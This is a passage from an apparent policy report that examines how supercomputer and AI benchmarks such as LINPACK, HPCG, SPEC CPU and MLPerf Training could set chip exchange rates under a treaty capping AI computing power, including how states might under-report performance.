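China, the United States and Japan could also each take first place. China first did so in 2010, and the lead then changed hands among the three, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). A country that has finished first in a test will find it harder to reject the test as biased, although a treaty would offer no first place to win.

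None of these reasons concerns how well LINPACK represents the work people do on supercomputers. Dongarra warned in 1993 that his figures "should in no way be used to judge the overall performance" of a computer, since they covered a single type of problem.

### HPCG and the case of Fugaku and TaihuLight

A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), shows how much that choice of problem matters. It also solves a system of equations, but almost all entries in the table are zero, as in many physical simulations. The computer starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. Each step reads the stored entries from memory and does only a little arithmetic with each, so memory and communication between processors usually limit the speed.

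Japan's Fugaku and China's Sunway TaihuLight have both led the TOP500 list. The LINPACK and HPCG results in this table come from the November 2020 list of TOP500 (2020):

| | Fugaku (PFLOP/s) | TaihuLight (PFLOP/s) | Worth of one Fugaku, in TaihuLights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 537 | 125 | 4.3 |
| LINPACK | 442 | 93 | 4.8 |
| HPCG | 16.0 | 0.48 | 33 |

Suppose Japan and China had agreed in 2020 to hold equal amounts of computing power. For each Fugaku Japan held, China could have had nearly five TaihuLights under LINPACK or 33 under HPCG. The LINPACK rate differs by only 11% from the rate based on peak performance, so running the test added little to what negotiators could have read in the specifications.

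Memory probably explains most of the difference between Fugaku and TaihuLight on HPCG. Fugaku, whose processors have high-bandwidth memory, reached 3.0% of its peak in the HPCG ranking, against 0.4% for TaihuLight. Both percentages are very low, and HPCG is no more typical than LINPACK. Most scientific programs probably fall between the two, so an exchange rate based on either alone would reflect an extreme case.

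HPCG has remained a supplement. Its first list, in 2014, had 15 entries, and by 2021 it had over 220, about 100 of which were also on the TOP500 list (HPCG 2021). Participation is also voluntary. Germany's JUPITER Booster, fifth on LINPACK in June 2026, had no HPCG submission by then.

### The HPC Challenge suite

Ten years before HPCG, US researchers had already tried to broaden the comparison. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported HPC Challenge, a suite of seven tests that Dongarra and Luszczek (2004), in *Introduction to the HPCChallenge Benchmark Suite*, presented as an addition to the TOP500. One of the tests was LINPACK. The others measured:

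- the multiplication of matrices
- the speed of reading and writing long rows of numbers in memory
- updates at random places in memory
- the transposition of a large matrix, which puts a heavy load on the network
- a Fourier transform
- the delay and bandwidth of messages between processors.

The tests differ in how predictably a program moves through memory and how often it reuses data. Together they were meant to set approximate bounds on the speed of real applications. Dongarra and Luszczek argued that no single test can compare supercomputers accurately. They wrote that LINPACK made inexpensive clusters look like much better value than sophisticated machines, although even a small share of random memory accesses can slow a program considerably on hardware that doesn't hide the delay.

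Two of the suite's rules would be useful under a cap. The data must fill almost all the available memory, so a site can't lower its score by choosing a tiny problem. Each site must also submit a baseline run with the supplied code, and may add an optimised run with information about its changes. The difference between the two results shows how much tuning raises the score. But the optimised run is optional, so a state that wanted a low rating would leave it out.

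Dongarra and Luszczek suggested using the suite rather than rankings based on a single test, but the TOP500 organisers still rank machines by LINPACK. One likely reason is that somebody would have to decide how to weight the suite's seven results to produce a ranking, a problem the 1988 export panel had avoided by keeping its tests separate. A new test would also have broken the comparison with earlier lists. And a site that has tuned its machine for one test has to do more work for each additional test, with less publicity to gain.

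### HPL-MxP and lower precision

Like the APP formula, LINPACK rates only 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to AI chips. A variant called HPL-MxP allows one of the shortcuts that the TOP500 rules forbid. The computer does most of the arithmetic in a short format such as FP16, then refines the approximate solution until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one.

The results for LineShine and El Capitan, the US machine that led the list before it, are in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026):

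| | LineShine (PFLOP/s) | El Capitan (PFLOP/s) | Worth of one LineShine, in El Capitans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance, 64-bit | 2,736 | 2,821 | 0.97 |
| LINPACK | 2,198 | 1,809 | 1.22 |
| HPCG | 22.0 | 17.4 | 1.26 |
| HPL-MxP | 7,923 | 16,700 | 0.47 |

El Capitan used about 3% fewer cores for the HPL-MxP run than for LINPACK, so the table slightly understates its lead in the last row. LineShine, which has no separate accelerators, runs 3.6 times as fast at lower precision, while El Capitan, which uses AMD's MI300A accelerators, runs more than nine times as fast.

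The gap is wider for a machine built for AI. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, uses Nvidia's B200 chips and runs HPL-MxP 24 times as fast as LINPACK. One LineShine equals 16 CHIE-4s on LINPACK, 5.9 on HPCG and 2.4 on HPL-MxP. A treaty on AI computing that used LINPACK would therefore let the owner of the B200s hold nearly seven times as many of them as one that used HPL-MxP.

Under a cap, the Chinese government would have little reason to mention LineShine's first place, and its negotiators could reasonably argue that the machine's fourth place on HPL-MxP is a better indicator of AI performance. That would be a fair point for training, but HPL-MxP still works on a dense table with a lot of arithmetic per byte, so it is a poor indicator of decode performance.

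### China's absence and return

China kept its fastest machines off the list for several years, but accounts differ on when this began. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) dates the last Chinese LINPACK submission before LineShine to 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, and Reuters gives 2023. The dates may differ partly because the sources count different things, since a country can withhold its leading machines and still submit smaller ones.

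The reasons for China's withdrawal from the TOP500 are clearer than its date. The United States had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on its export blacklist, including the manufacturer Sugon and the centre in Wuxi that runs TaihuLight. Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not allowed to submit results, and Tom's Hardware reports that the aim was to avoid American attention. Reuters also links the withdrawal to US controls on chips and computing.

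Two Chinese supercomputers, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, never appeared on the TOP500 list, although experts believed each was capable of more than 1,000 PFLOP/s. Both appeared in scientific papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. Anyone who relied on the list in those years would have seriously underestimated China's computing power.

China returned in June 2026 with LineShine. Tom's Hardware suggests that disclosure had become less risky because the machine uses only Chinese technology, which left Washington no foreign parts to cut off, and reportedly received no public funding. Addison Snell, head of the analysis firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition but not by the machine's speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California saw the disclosure as an attempt to persuade the world that export controls are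 useless. These explanations are compatible, and in all of them China expected to benefit from publishing the result.

LineShine was still first in November 2026, and the ten fastest systems had not changed since June. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and noted that China had reported no other large system. The Chinese financial website 东方财富网 reported in *TOP500新增28套超算* that two Chinese chips, a Hygon processor and a MetaX GPU, had debuted lower on the list.

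American companies leave gaps in the list too. Microsoft has submitted a system with H100 chips, but most large cloud companies don't take part. Reuters cites a 2025 study which found that Colossus, a system built by Elon Musk's xAI, was probably more powerful than El Capitan. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication Открытые системы, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five US cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Because the list misses most of these machines, it can't show how much AI computing power either country has.

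A voluntary test therefore measures only what a state or company chooses to show, when it chooses to show it. This is less of a problem for setting an exchange rate than for measuring total computing power. Inspectors could determine the rate from a few samples of each type of chip, however many the owner has, if they know about every type and can ensure that the test runs at full speed. To apply a cap, they would also have to find and count the machines, which they can't do with a benchmark.

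## SPEC CPU, a set of programs chosen by competitors

For more than three decades, makers of ordinary computers have published scores that combine results from many programs. In 1988 rival manufacturers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that develops benchmarks. Its SPEC CPU suites measure general-purpose processors together with their memory and compilers, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. SPEC CPU doesn't test AI accelerators, so its scores can't provide an exchange rate between AI chips. But its members have to agree on a basket of programs while knowing that the choice affects their own rank, as two states would under a treaty.

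SPEC released the current version, SPEC CPU 2026, in May (SPEC, 2026) and retired the 2017 version on 17 November. The new version contains 52 benchmarks made from 38 applications, including a Python interpreter, a chess engine and an ocean model. The committee that chose them from more than 70 candidates includes AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. It also includes the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems, which was on the previous committee under its former name, Inspur (SPEC, 2017). Huawei, which designs its own processors, is not on the committee.

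### How the members choose programs

From February 2020 to March 2023, SPEC invited people outside its member companies to propose programs, offering up to $9,000 for each one that reached the final suite. A candidate first had to give correct answers on at least one Windows and one Unix system. The submitter then supplied inputs of several sizes, and SPEC checked that the program spent at least 95% of its time computing. After tests on a wider range of hardware, the CPU subcommittee decided whether to recommend the program, and a higher body, the Open Systems Group, made the final decision. SPEC accepted 24 of the 33 outside candidates.

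Most of the work is getting each program to run on every member's machines. *SPEC CPU2000* (Henning, 2000) describes a week in February 1999 when employees of competing companies met to do this in a room full of workstations from Sun, HP, Intel, IBM and others. They had 34 candidate programs, of which only 19 ran on all 18 platforms. By the end of the week they had cut the outstanding errors from 100 to 49, often by helping each other at the same screen.

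SPEC also had to decide when two machines had done the same work. One program recognised faces by repeatedly improving its result, and small rounding differences made some machines stop after fewer repetitions than others. SPEC allowed the number of repetitions to differ by 20% for a single face, but by only 0.1% for all faces together. Language models pose a similar problem, because a rounding difference can change one word of an answer and, as a result, the answer's length. A treaty could likewise tolerate differences in the length of single answers and limit the difference in their total length.

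Before voting, all members handed over technical data about the candidate programs at the same time, such as how they used memory, and the subcommittee kept the data confidential. Members tended to favour programs with many users and to reject those that duplicated other candidates. Henning, who was the subcommittee's secretary and worked for the computer maker Compaq, admits that members were tempted to vote for programs that helped their employers. He says they were restrained because they generally didn't know how fast a candidate ran on a competitor's next machine, and because anyone who openly argued for a program on the grounds that it helped their company would have lost support.

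Both restraints would be weaker between two states. Negotiators can use the roofline model to estimate from datasheets which AI workloads suit which chip. A company that pushes a favourable program at SPEC needs votes from other companies that the program might hurt, but each state would have to persuade only the other. They would probably trade one favourable workload for another.

SPEC also retires programs. It left some out of the 2026 suites because it couldn't update them, and others because they added little information. heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* notes with surprise that the graphics program Blender is gone without a replacement. There is no formula for converting old scores into new ones, so under a treaty every new set of programs would reopen negotiations over the exchange rate. Even a new input for an old program can change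 the rate. A server with Digital's new Alpha processor was 1.61 times as fast as one with the older Alpha on the 1995 version of a benchmark based on the gcc compiler, and 2.03 times as fast on the 2000 version, which compiled much larger programs.

More than six years passed between the open call and the release of SPEC CPU 2026. A basket of AI workloads that took as long to negotiate would be out of date before anyone used it.

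### Base and peak results

SPEC distributes its programs as source code, and testers compile them with settings of their choice. Because these settings affect speed, SPEC defines two kinds of result. For a base result, the tester must use the same compiler and settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, with small exceptions for programs that would otherwise not run. For a peak result, the tester may tune the settings for each program separately. The tester may also rebuild a program using data collected during a trial run, which is not allowed for base results. Testers must publish the base result but may omit the peak result.

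In Henning's tests, a fluid dynamics program ran 70% faster with peak tuning than with base tuning on the same machine.

SPEC's other rules mostly guard against exaggeration. Testers may not use "benchmark specials", which are optimisations so narrowly fitted to a SPEC program that they don't help ordinary software. A company can show that an optimisation isn't one of these by using it to speed up an independently written, real program by more than 1.75%. The compiler and hardware must be available to customers. Testers run each program either three times and use the median, or twice and use the slower run. SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, though others must be able to reproduce a published result.

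These rules would do little to stop a state under a cap from under-reporting. It could compile its programs with mediocre settings, report the slower of two runs, and keep its best compiler out of the test on the grounds that no customer can buy it. Asking for a peak result would not help, because any valid base result is also a valid peak result.

A treaty would still need peak results, but produced under different rules. Base results suit a customer who doesn't want to tune each program. An AI developer that runs one model on tens of thousands of chips has a strong reason to tune it, so a base result would understate the chips' useful work. The treaty would have to let the rival's engineers do some of the tuning, with access to unreleased software, and count the fastest correct run. The ban on benchmark specials would then protect the chip's owner, since the rival could otherwise raise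 the chip's rating with a trick that works only in the test.

### The reference machine and the geometric mean

SPEC turns each running time into a ratio:

ratio = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine

The reference machine for SPEC CPU 2026 is a Lenovo server with an Ampere eMAG processor, a chip from 2019. The server took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello, so a machine that takes 2,956 seconds gets a ratio of 12.7. In the throughput tests, the machine being tested runs several copies of a program at once, and SPEC multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. The score for a suite is the geometric mean of its ratios, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratios.

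The two invented chips from the roofline example show why the kind of mean matters. Suppose that a memory-bound job takes chip A 12 minutes and chip B 10 minutes, and that a compute-bound job takes A 10 minutes and B 25. One B is then worth 1.2 A chips on the first job and 0.4 on the second, as before. An older chip, C, needs 60 minutes for the first job and 20 for the second. Any of the three can serve as the reference:

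| Reference chip | Arithmetic mean for A | Arithmetic mean for B | Worth of one B by arithmetic mean | Worth of one B by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| B | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| C | 3.50 | 3.40 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

If one state holds 100,000 A chips, then under the arithmetic mean its rival may hold anywhere from 103,000 to 167,000 B chips, depending only on the reference. Each state would insist on its own chip as the reference, because that makes the rival's chip look more valuable. Under the geometric mean, the rival may hold about 144,000 B chips whatever the reference, because the reference times appear in both chips' scores and cancel out when B's score is divided by A's, leaving √(12/10 × 10/25) = 0.69.

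### The dispute over the geometric mean

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for ratios of this kind, because the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't follow the total time that a computer needs for its work. He took his example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper. The weights are the shares of the two programs in the workload, and lower numbers are better:

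| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (weight 0.6) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2 (weight 0.4) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean of the times | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean of the times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest by the first mean and the fastest by the second. If the weights describe what a user runs, the user of Y waits longest, so Smith is right about this case. But Fleming and Wallace had already made the same point with these figures and recommended averaging raw times where those times are meaningful, so the two papers disagree less than Smith's wording suggests.

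McCalpin (2003), in *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*, agreed with Smith. He divided the amount of each kind of work by the machine's speed at it and added up the times, which is equivalent to taking a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds. According to McCalpin, who worked at IBM, no other average shows diminishing returns as one kind of work speeds up. Smith had illustrated the problem with two programs that do equal amounts of work. If one always runs at 1 MFLOP/s and the other speeds up to 1,000 MFLOP/s, the combined speed stays below 2 MFLOP/s, but the geometric mean rises to about 32.

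For chips A and B, total time gives a different exchange rate for each mix of jobs. If each job runs once, A needs 22 minutes and B needs 35, so one B is worth 0.63 of an A. If the memory-bound job runs ten times as often as the other, one B is worth 1.04 A chips, and if the other job runs ten times as often, it is worth 0.43. The geometric mean is 0.69 for every mix. It can be badly wrong for any particular mix, but the negotiators would have to know the mix to do better.

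McCalpin himself listed the source of the work amounts among the "big issues". A supercomputing centre can get them by counting the jobs it runs, but two rival states would each have their own mix. Statisticians who compare price levels between countries face the same difficulty, and use weights that reflect each side's own spending. The organisers of the AI benchmark MLPerf avoid the question by publishing no summary score. That isn't an option for a treaty that needs one number. If the states can't agree on the mix, the geometric mean at least removes the argument over which chip to use as the reference.

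Under a cap, an owner gains by making its chips look slow, and this is easier when chips are scored by total time than by the geometric mean. If ten programs each take the same time on an honestly tested chip and the owner slows one of them down tenfold, total time rises by 90%, and so does the number of chips the owner may hold. Under the geometric mean, that number rises by only 26%. In a sales contest, where sellers want their chips to look fast, the geometric mean is easier to manipulate, because a tenfold speedup of one program raises it by 26% but cuts total time by only 9%. SPEC had this problem with its first suite, when a software tool made one of the six floating-point programs up to ten times as fast, which by itself could raise the floating-point score by 47%. SPEC left the program out of the next suite.

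McCalpin also tested how well a simple formula could replace a basket of programs. He estimated each machine's speed from its peak performance and memory bandwidth, adjusting for the size of its cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor). The estimates matched 939 published floating-point scores with a typical error of 16%. That figure probably understates the formula's error on other data, because he fitted the formula to the same scores and inferred the bandwidth from one of the suite's own programs. Still, peak performance and memory bandwidth explained much of what a long list of programs measured, and a formula of this kind leaves less room for under-reporting.

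### Programs that change the order

Henning's results include two Alpha workstations with the same processor at the same clock speed. The AlphaStation 500/500 has a large cache, and the Personal Workstation 500au has a smaller but faster one. By the geometric mean of the 12 integer programs, the AlphaStation leads by 1.6%. Without mcf, an optimisation program that benefits from the large cache, it trails by 1.0%.

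Including or excluding a single program can also change which of two architectures leads. Microprocessor Report's *First SPEC95 Results Pump Up HP, IBM* (1995) gives results for Digital's Alpha 21064A and for the PowerPC 604 in an IBM machine. Across four of the suite's eight integer programs (the board game Go, a processor simulator, a compiler and a compression program), the Alpha leads by 0.8%. Without Go, the PowerPC leads by 1.5%. These figures cover only half the suite and are not an official ranking. In the full comparison of manufacturers, the change from the 1992 programs to those of 1995 narrowed Digital's lead but did not end it.

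The latest change of programs, in SPEC CPU 2026, had even less effect. ServeTheHome tested desktop chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia with the new suite and found no significant shift in their relative positions. When a suite has a dozen or more varied programs, replacing some of them seems to change the order only of chips whose scores were already close.

An exchange rate, however, depends on how large the lead is, as well as on which machine leads. Henning's server with the new Alpha processor was worth 1.4 to 4.9 of the older servers, depending on the program. The geometric mean was 1.7 for the integer programs and 2.2 for the floating-point programs. SPEC has kept separate scores for the two groups.

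A small basket of AI workloads would be more sensitive still. With one memory-bound and one compute-bound job, chip B is worth 0.69 of an A. Adding a second memory-bound job with the same speed ratio would raise that to 0.83, and adding a second compute-bound job instead would lower it to 0.58. The owner of the B chips could hold 120,000 of them with the extra memory-bound job and 173,000 with the extra compute-bound job. SPEC's practice of rejecting redundant programs limits such hidden weighting, but two states would first have to agree on which workloads are redundant.

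## MLPerf Training and the time to reach a set quality

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks for AI chips, roughly like SPEC for ordinary processors. It began in 2018 as a joint project of companies and universities, and the industry consortium MLCommons now runs it. MLCommons publishes results about twice a year for MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Other MLPerf tests cover running trained models.

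### Why speed alone misleads in training

LINPACK involves a known number of operations, so a machine that does more of them per second finishes sooner. In training, a system can process more examples per second and still finish later, because it may need more examples to reach the same quality.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from the first round. ResNet-50, a model that recognises objects in photographs, needed about 64 epochs (passes over the training data) to reach the target accuracy of 74.9% at a batch size of about 4,000 images. At 16,000 images it could need more than 80 epochs, which raised total computation by 30%. The system adjusts the model once per batch, so larger batches mean fewer adjustments per epoch. Larger batches also let more chips work at once, which usually raises the number of images processed per second. But if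 the larger batch let a system process 25% more images per second, training would still take about 4% longer.

Low-precision number formats can cause a similar loss. A brief speed test would not detect it, because a low-precision run's error may diverge from a full-precision run's only after tens of epochs. With some formats, the model never becomes as accurate.

MLPerf therefore measures time to train. The clock starts when the system first touches the training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target quality on the validation data. The original rules left out the start-up of the machine, the reformatting of the data and up to 20 minutes for setting up the model. If two systems contain different numbers of chips, the exchange rate for one test is

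worth of one B chip, in A chips = (number of A chips × A's time) ÷ (number of B chips × B's time)

The effect of batch size is larger for some recent models than it was for ResNet-50. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who write new tests, lists how many training examples the models need at different batch sizes:

| Test | Batch size | Examples needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | 1,152 → 4,608 | 313,000 → 488,000 | 56% |
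| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining | 16 → 128 | 162,000 → 346,000 | 114% |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 512 → 4,096 | 7.2 → 15.3 million | 114% |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 8 → 128 | 3,200 → 11,300 | 254% |

A large cluster needs large batches to keep all its chips busy, so it tends to need more training examples than a small one to reach the same quality. An exchange rate based on tokens per second would not account for these extra examples and would overrate chips in large clusters. This is a second reason, besides the network, for a treaty to state the cluster size.

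### What the closed division fixes

An earlier competition called DAWNBench also measured time to train, but entrants could change the model and the training method, which made hardware hard to compare. MLPerf allows such changes only in its open division. In the closed division, which is meant for direct comparisons, everyone trains the same model in a mathematically equivalent way. MLCommons supplies reference code that defines the work but isn't tuned for speed, and entrants may rewrite it for their own chips.

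| Setting | Rule in the closed division |
|---|---|
| Model, data, order of the data, target quality | Fixed |
| Sequence length | Fixed by the test, for example at 4,096 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Batch size | Free, sometimes with a minimum |
| Learning rate and similar settings | Free within limits |
| Precision | Free among approved formats, if the model reaches the target |
| Number of chips and parallelism settings | Free, if the mathematics stays the same |
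| Programming framework and low-level code | Free, if the mathematics stays the same |

**Hyperparameters** are settings of the training procedure, such as the learning rate, which determines how much each step changes the model. MLPerf limits which of them entrants may tune, so that companies with the most computing power for trial runs don't gain an advantage. For one test in the November 2025 round, AMD lists only three that entrants may tune: the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up phase. Entrants may choose the batch size, as they may choose the problem size in LINPACK, because systems of different sizes work best at different values.

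Time to train improves on datasheet ratings most in how it handles numerical precision. IFP's estimate of the American lead in new computing power more than doubled when IFP rated chips in FP4 instead of FP8, and datasheets give no basis for deciding which format is right. In MLPerf, a result counts only if the model still reaches the target quality, whatever the format. The reference code must use 32-bit numbers or BF16, but entrants may use shorter formats from an approved list, which Dell Technologies includes in its introduction to the rules.

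As of November 2025, Nvidia was the only chipmaker whose hardware had met the targets with FP4 calculations. AMD followed in June 2026 with a variant called MXFP4. It trained Llama 3.1 8B entirely in this format, but switched to FP8 partway through fine-tuning Llama 2 70B because the model would otherwise have missed its target. A new training recipe could therefore have changed the exchange rate between the two companies' chips within seven months. In the June round, Cisco used FP8 on Nvidia's chips and a mixture of BF16 and MXFP4 on AMD's, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026). A state that wanted a low rating could stay with BF16 and say that its engineers had not got FP4 to work, which outsiders would struggle to disprove.

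**Reference convergence points** record how many examples the reference code needs to reach the target. A test's developers measure them for at least three batch sizes, using at least twice as many random starting points for each as the number of runs required of an entrant. A program compares every entry with these figures. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, if a model reaches its target in fewer epochs than the reference code did with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons adjusts the entry's time upwards.

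The convergence check is designed to catch only models that learn suspiciously fast. Suppose a small cluster could train Llama 3.1 8B efficiently with a batch size of 16, but its owner chose 128. If the number of examples per second stayed the same, training would take 2.1 times as long, and each chip would appear to be worth less than half as much, without the owner breaking any convergence rule. Under a cap, inspectors could prevent this by calculating the training time from the measured examples per second and the lowest number of examples needed to reach the set quality in the reference data, provided that the system runs well at the corresponding batch size.

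The same system needs more epochs on some runs than on others, so MLPerf requires repeated runs to reduce the influence of luck. Most tests require ten runs, but the expensive pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B required three. MLPerf discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, so with three runs only the middle one counts. MLCommons puts the remaining uncertainty at very roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for others. If two times were each wrong by 5% in opposite directions, the exchange rate would be wrong by about 10%, or 10,000 chips in an allowance of 100,000. A state could also repeat the test in private and submit its slowest valid runs, unless inspectors watched every run.

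### Rivals as reviewers

MLPerf entrants submit their code, logs and system descriptions, then review one another's entries, with no outside inspectorate. Under MLPerf's submission rules as of May 2024, the review takes about three weeks. A committee with a representative of every entrant tries to settle objections by consensus. If that fails, each organisation has one vote, which it may use even when the dispute concerns its own entry. The reason given in the rules is that the entrant's competitors also vote, which balances the interests.

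A company that defends a bad result in MLPerf is usually outvoted because there are two dozen entrants, but every serious dispute between two states would end in a tie. MLPerf breaks ties by giving a vote to a chair who has not submitted results, or to a random number generator if no such person is available. A treaty would need a third party that both sides trusted, or a rule that applies automatically when they disagree.

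The reviewers' aims would also change, because under a cap they would have to catch results that are too slow. Catching these requires more knowledge of the rival's software. MLPerf provides much of this knowledge, because every entrant has to publish the code needed to repeat its result. But neither Washington nor Beijing would readily publish the training software of its leading laboratories.

Hyperparameter borrowing, a step in MLPerf's review, could be more useful to a treaty than to MLPerf itself. After seeing the first results, an entrant may borrow another's hyperparameters for a test and rerun it with nothing else changed. In the first two rounds this improved several entries, mostly when the two systems were of similar size. It worked even between systems that used different number formats and between ordinary processors, GPUs and TPUs. In a talk on the same work, Mattson (2020)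 called hyperparameters "surprisingly portable at similar scales". Under a cap, neither state would borrow settings that made its own chips look faster, but a treaty could let each side choose hyperparameters for the other's run and count the faster result. This would reveal little about either chip's design.

Treaty rules would also have to forbid states from withdrawing results. MLPerf entrants receive a summary of all results on the day of submission and can withdraw any of their own for nearly three weeks afterward. A state under a cap would use this right to hide its best results.

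### Why MLPerf publishes no summary score

MLPerf reports a time for each test but no overall score for a system, though buyers would find one convenient. Mattson and colleagues give two reasons for omitting it. An overall score would need a weight for each test, and no set of weights represents everyone who uses AI systems. It would also mean less when entrants skip tests, which they may do because a chip is meant for only some applications or because a model can't train at the batch sizes that the largest systems need.

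The first reason applies less strongly to a treaty, which would have only two parties and a narrower purpose. If the parties mainly feared the training of large language models, they could leave out image generation and product recommendations, and agree to weight pretraining and reinforcement learning equally. These weights would be a political compromise, and the parties would have to revise them as training methods changed. Still, a negotiated number can be good enough for a cap even if it represents neither side's work exactly.

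Missing results would be a more serious problem, because a state could skip the tests on which its chips do best and blame immature software. Making every test compulsory would not help if the state could let a run fail. The parties could agree in advance that a chip without a valid result gets its paper rating for that test. Since a paper rating is an upper limit on speed, a state whose chip failed would lose part of its allowance.

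### The rounds of June and November 2026

The June round included 95 systems with 13 types of accelerator from 24 organisations, according to MLCommons (2026). Nvidia's chips had the fastest time on all seven tests. Nvidia reports that 8,192 of its GB300 GPUs completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes, and that 512 of them fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in 0.4 minutes. The round was AMD's first with training spread across several servers (AMD, 2026). Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* reports that no entrant used a competitor's chips on four of the seven tests. Nobody could therefore have calculated an exchange rate over the whole basket, even between American chipmakers.

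Each test covers a small part of a full training run, which keeps the cost down but leaves little time for anything to break. A two-minute test would mostly miss the malfunctions that IFP attributes to Huawei's software, which could cause long delays in a run of several weeks. The parties could add a longer run or count interruptions separately.

In November Nvidia entered Vera Rubin, the successor to GB300. Nvidia (2026) compared the two on all seven tests, using the same number of GPUs for both:

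| Test | Type of work | GPUs in each system | Worth of one Vera Rubin, in GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Pretraining, mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Pretraining, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining, dense model | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Fine-tuning, dense model | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.4 |
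| DLRMv4 | Recommendation | 128 | 1.4 |

Nvidia calculated these ratios, but it gives each entry's number so that readers can look up the times in MLCommons' results. For DeepSeek-V3 it also gives the times, which were 8.03 minutes for GB300 and 4.14 for Vera Rubin, a ratio of 1.94. Given MLCommons' uncertainty of about 5% per result, the difference between 1.5 and 1.6 could be chance, but not that between 1.4 and 1.94.

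If one state held 100,000 Vera Rubins, its rival could hold 140,000 GB300s under the reinforcement learning test and 194,000 under the DeepSeek-V3 test. Under the geometric mean of all seven tests, it could hold about 155,000, or 150,000 without DeepSeek-V3. The owner of the Vera Rubins would argue that reinforcement learning is the future of AI training, while the owner of the GB300s would argue that the treaty should focus on pretraining in large clusters. Both chips come from one company and share most of their software, so the ratio would probably vary more across tests for chips from rival countries.

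System size accounts for some of the difference between tests, since DeepSeek-V3 ran on 1,024 GPUs and the others on 128 or fewer. Comparing the two rounds suggests how much size can matter. On DeepSeek-V3, the 8,192 GB300s in June used about 16,500 GPU-minutes, and the 1,024 in November used about 8,200. Each GPU in the smaller system therefore did about twice as much useful work per minute, though better software may explain part of this, since five months passed between the rounds. If negotiators had compared November's 1,024 Vera Rubins with June's 8,192 GB300s, they would have rated one Vera Rubin at 3.9 GB300s instead of 1.94.

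Software alone can also change an exchange rate. The hardware stayed the same in the six months between the first two MLPerf rounds, but the best times for systems with 16 chips improved by a factor of 1.3 on average, even though MLPerf had raised several quality targets. Some of that improvement came from rule changes. After the November 2026 deadline, Nvidia reran three of the tests on Vera Rubin with newer software and reported shorter times, but nobody has reviewed those results.

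Google (2026) published ten results in November, some on its Ironwood TPUs and others on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Koparkar (2026) points out in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that only Nvidia's chips had results on every test, so the TPUs had no result on at least one. Google and Cisco each tested chips from two manufacturers, which is closer to what a treaty needs than a contest in which every company tunes its own product. Cisco makes neither of the accelerators it tested, so it had less reason than Google to favour one of them.

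### Who chooses the tests

A working group of MLCommons members writes the tests and the rules. Its leaders in late 2025 came from Meta and Nvidia, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*. Work on a round begins about 28 weeks before the deadline. Members propose subjects, and a task force turns a proposal into a test. An advisory board, which should include people from outside the competing companies, then approves the test or sends it back. The working group accepts approved tests by consensus or by a vote, and adds at most two per round.

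The suite changes much faster than SPEC's. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that two new tests replaced old ones in November 2025. MLCommons added two more in June 2026, and by November it had replaced Llama 3.1 405B and an older recommendation model with the Qwen3.5 and DLRMv4 tests. None of the seven tests from the first round remains. These frequent changes keep the tests close to current practice, but two states that followed them would have to renegotiate their exchange rate twice a year.

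Nvidia has an advantage that doesn't depend on votes. The reference code for a new test has to run without error on one of four approved servers, three with Nvidia chips and one with AMD chips. Other chipmakers therefore start by translating code written for a competitor's hardware.

### Chinese companies and Chinese models

China had a small part in MLPerf from early on. Lingjie Xu of Alibaba co-wrote the 2019 paper with engineers from Google, Intel and Nvidia. The 24 organisations in the June 2026 round did not include Alibaba, Huawei or any other chipmaker from mainland China.

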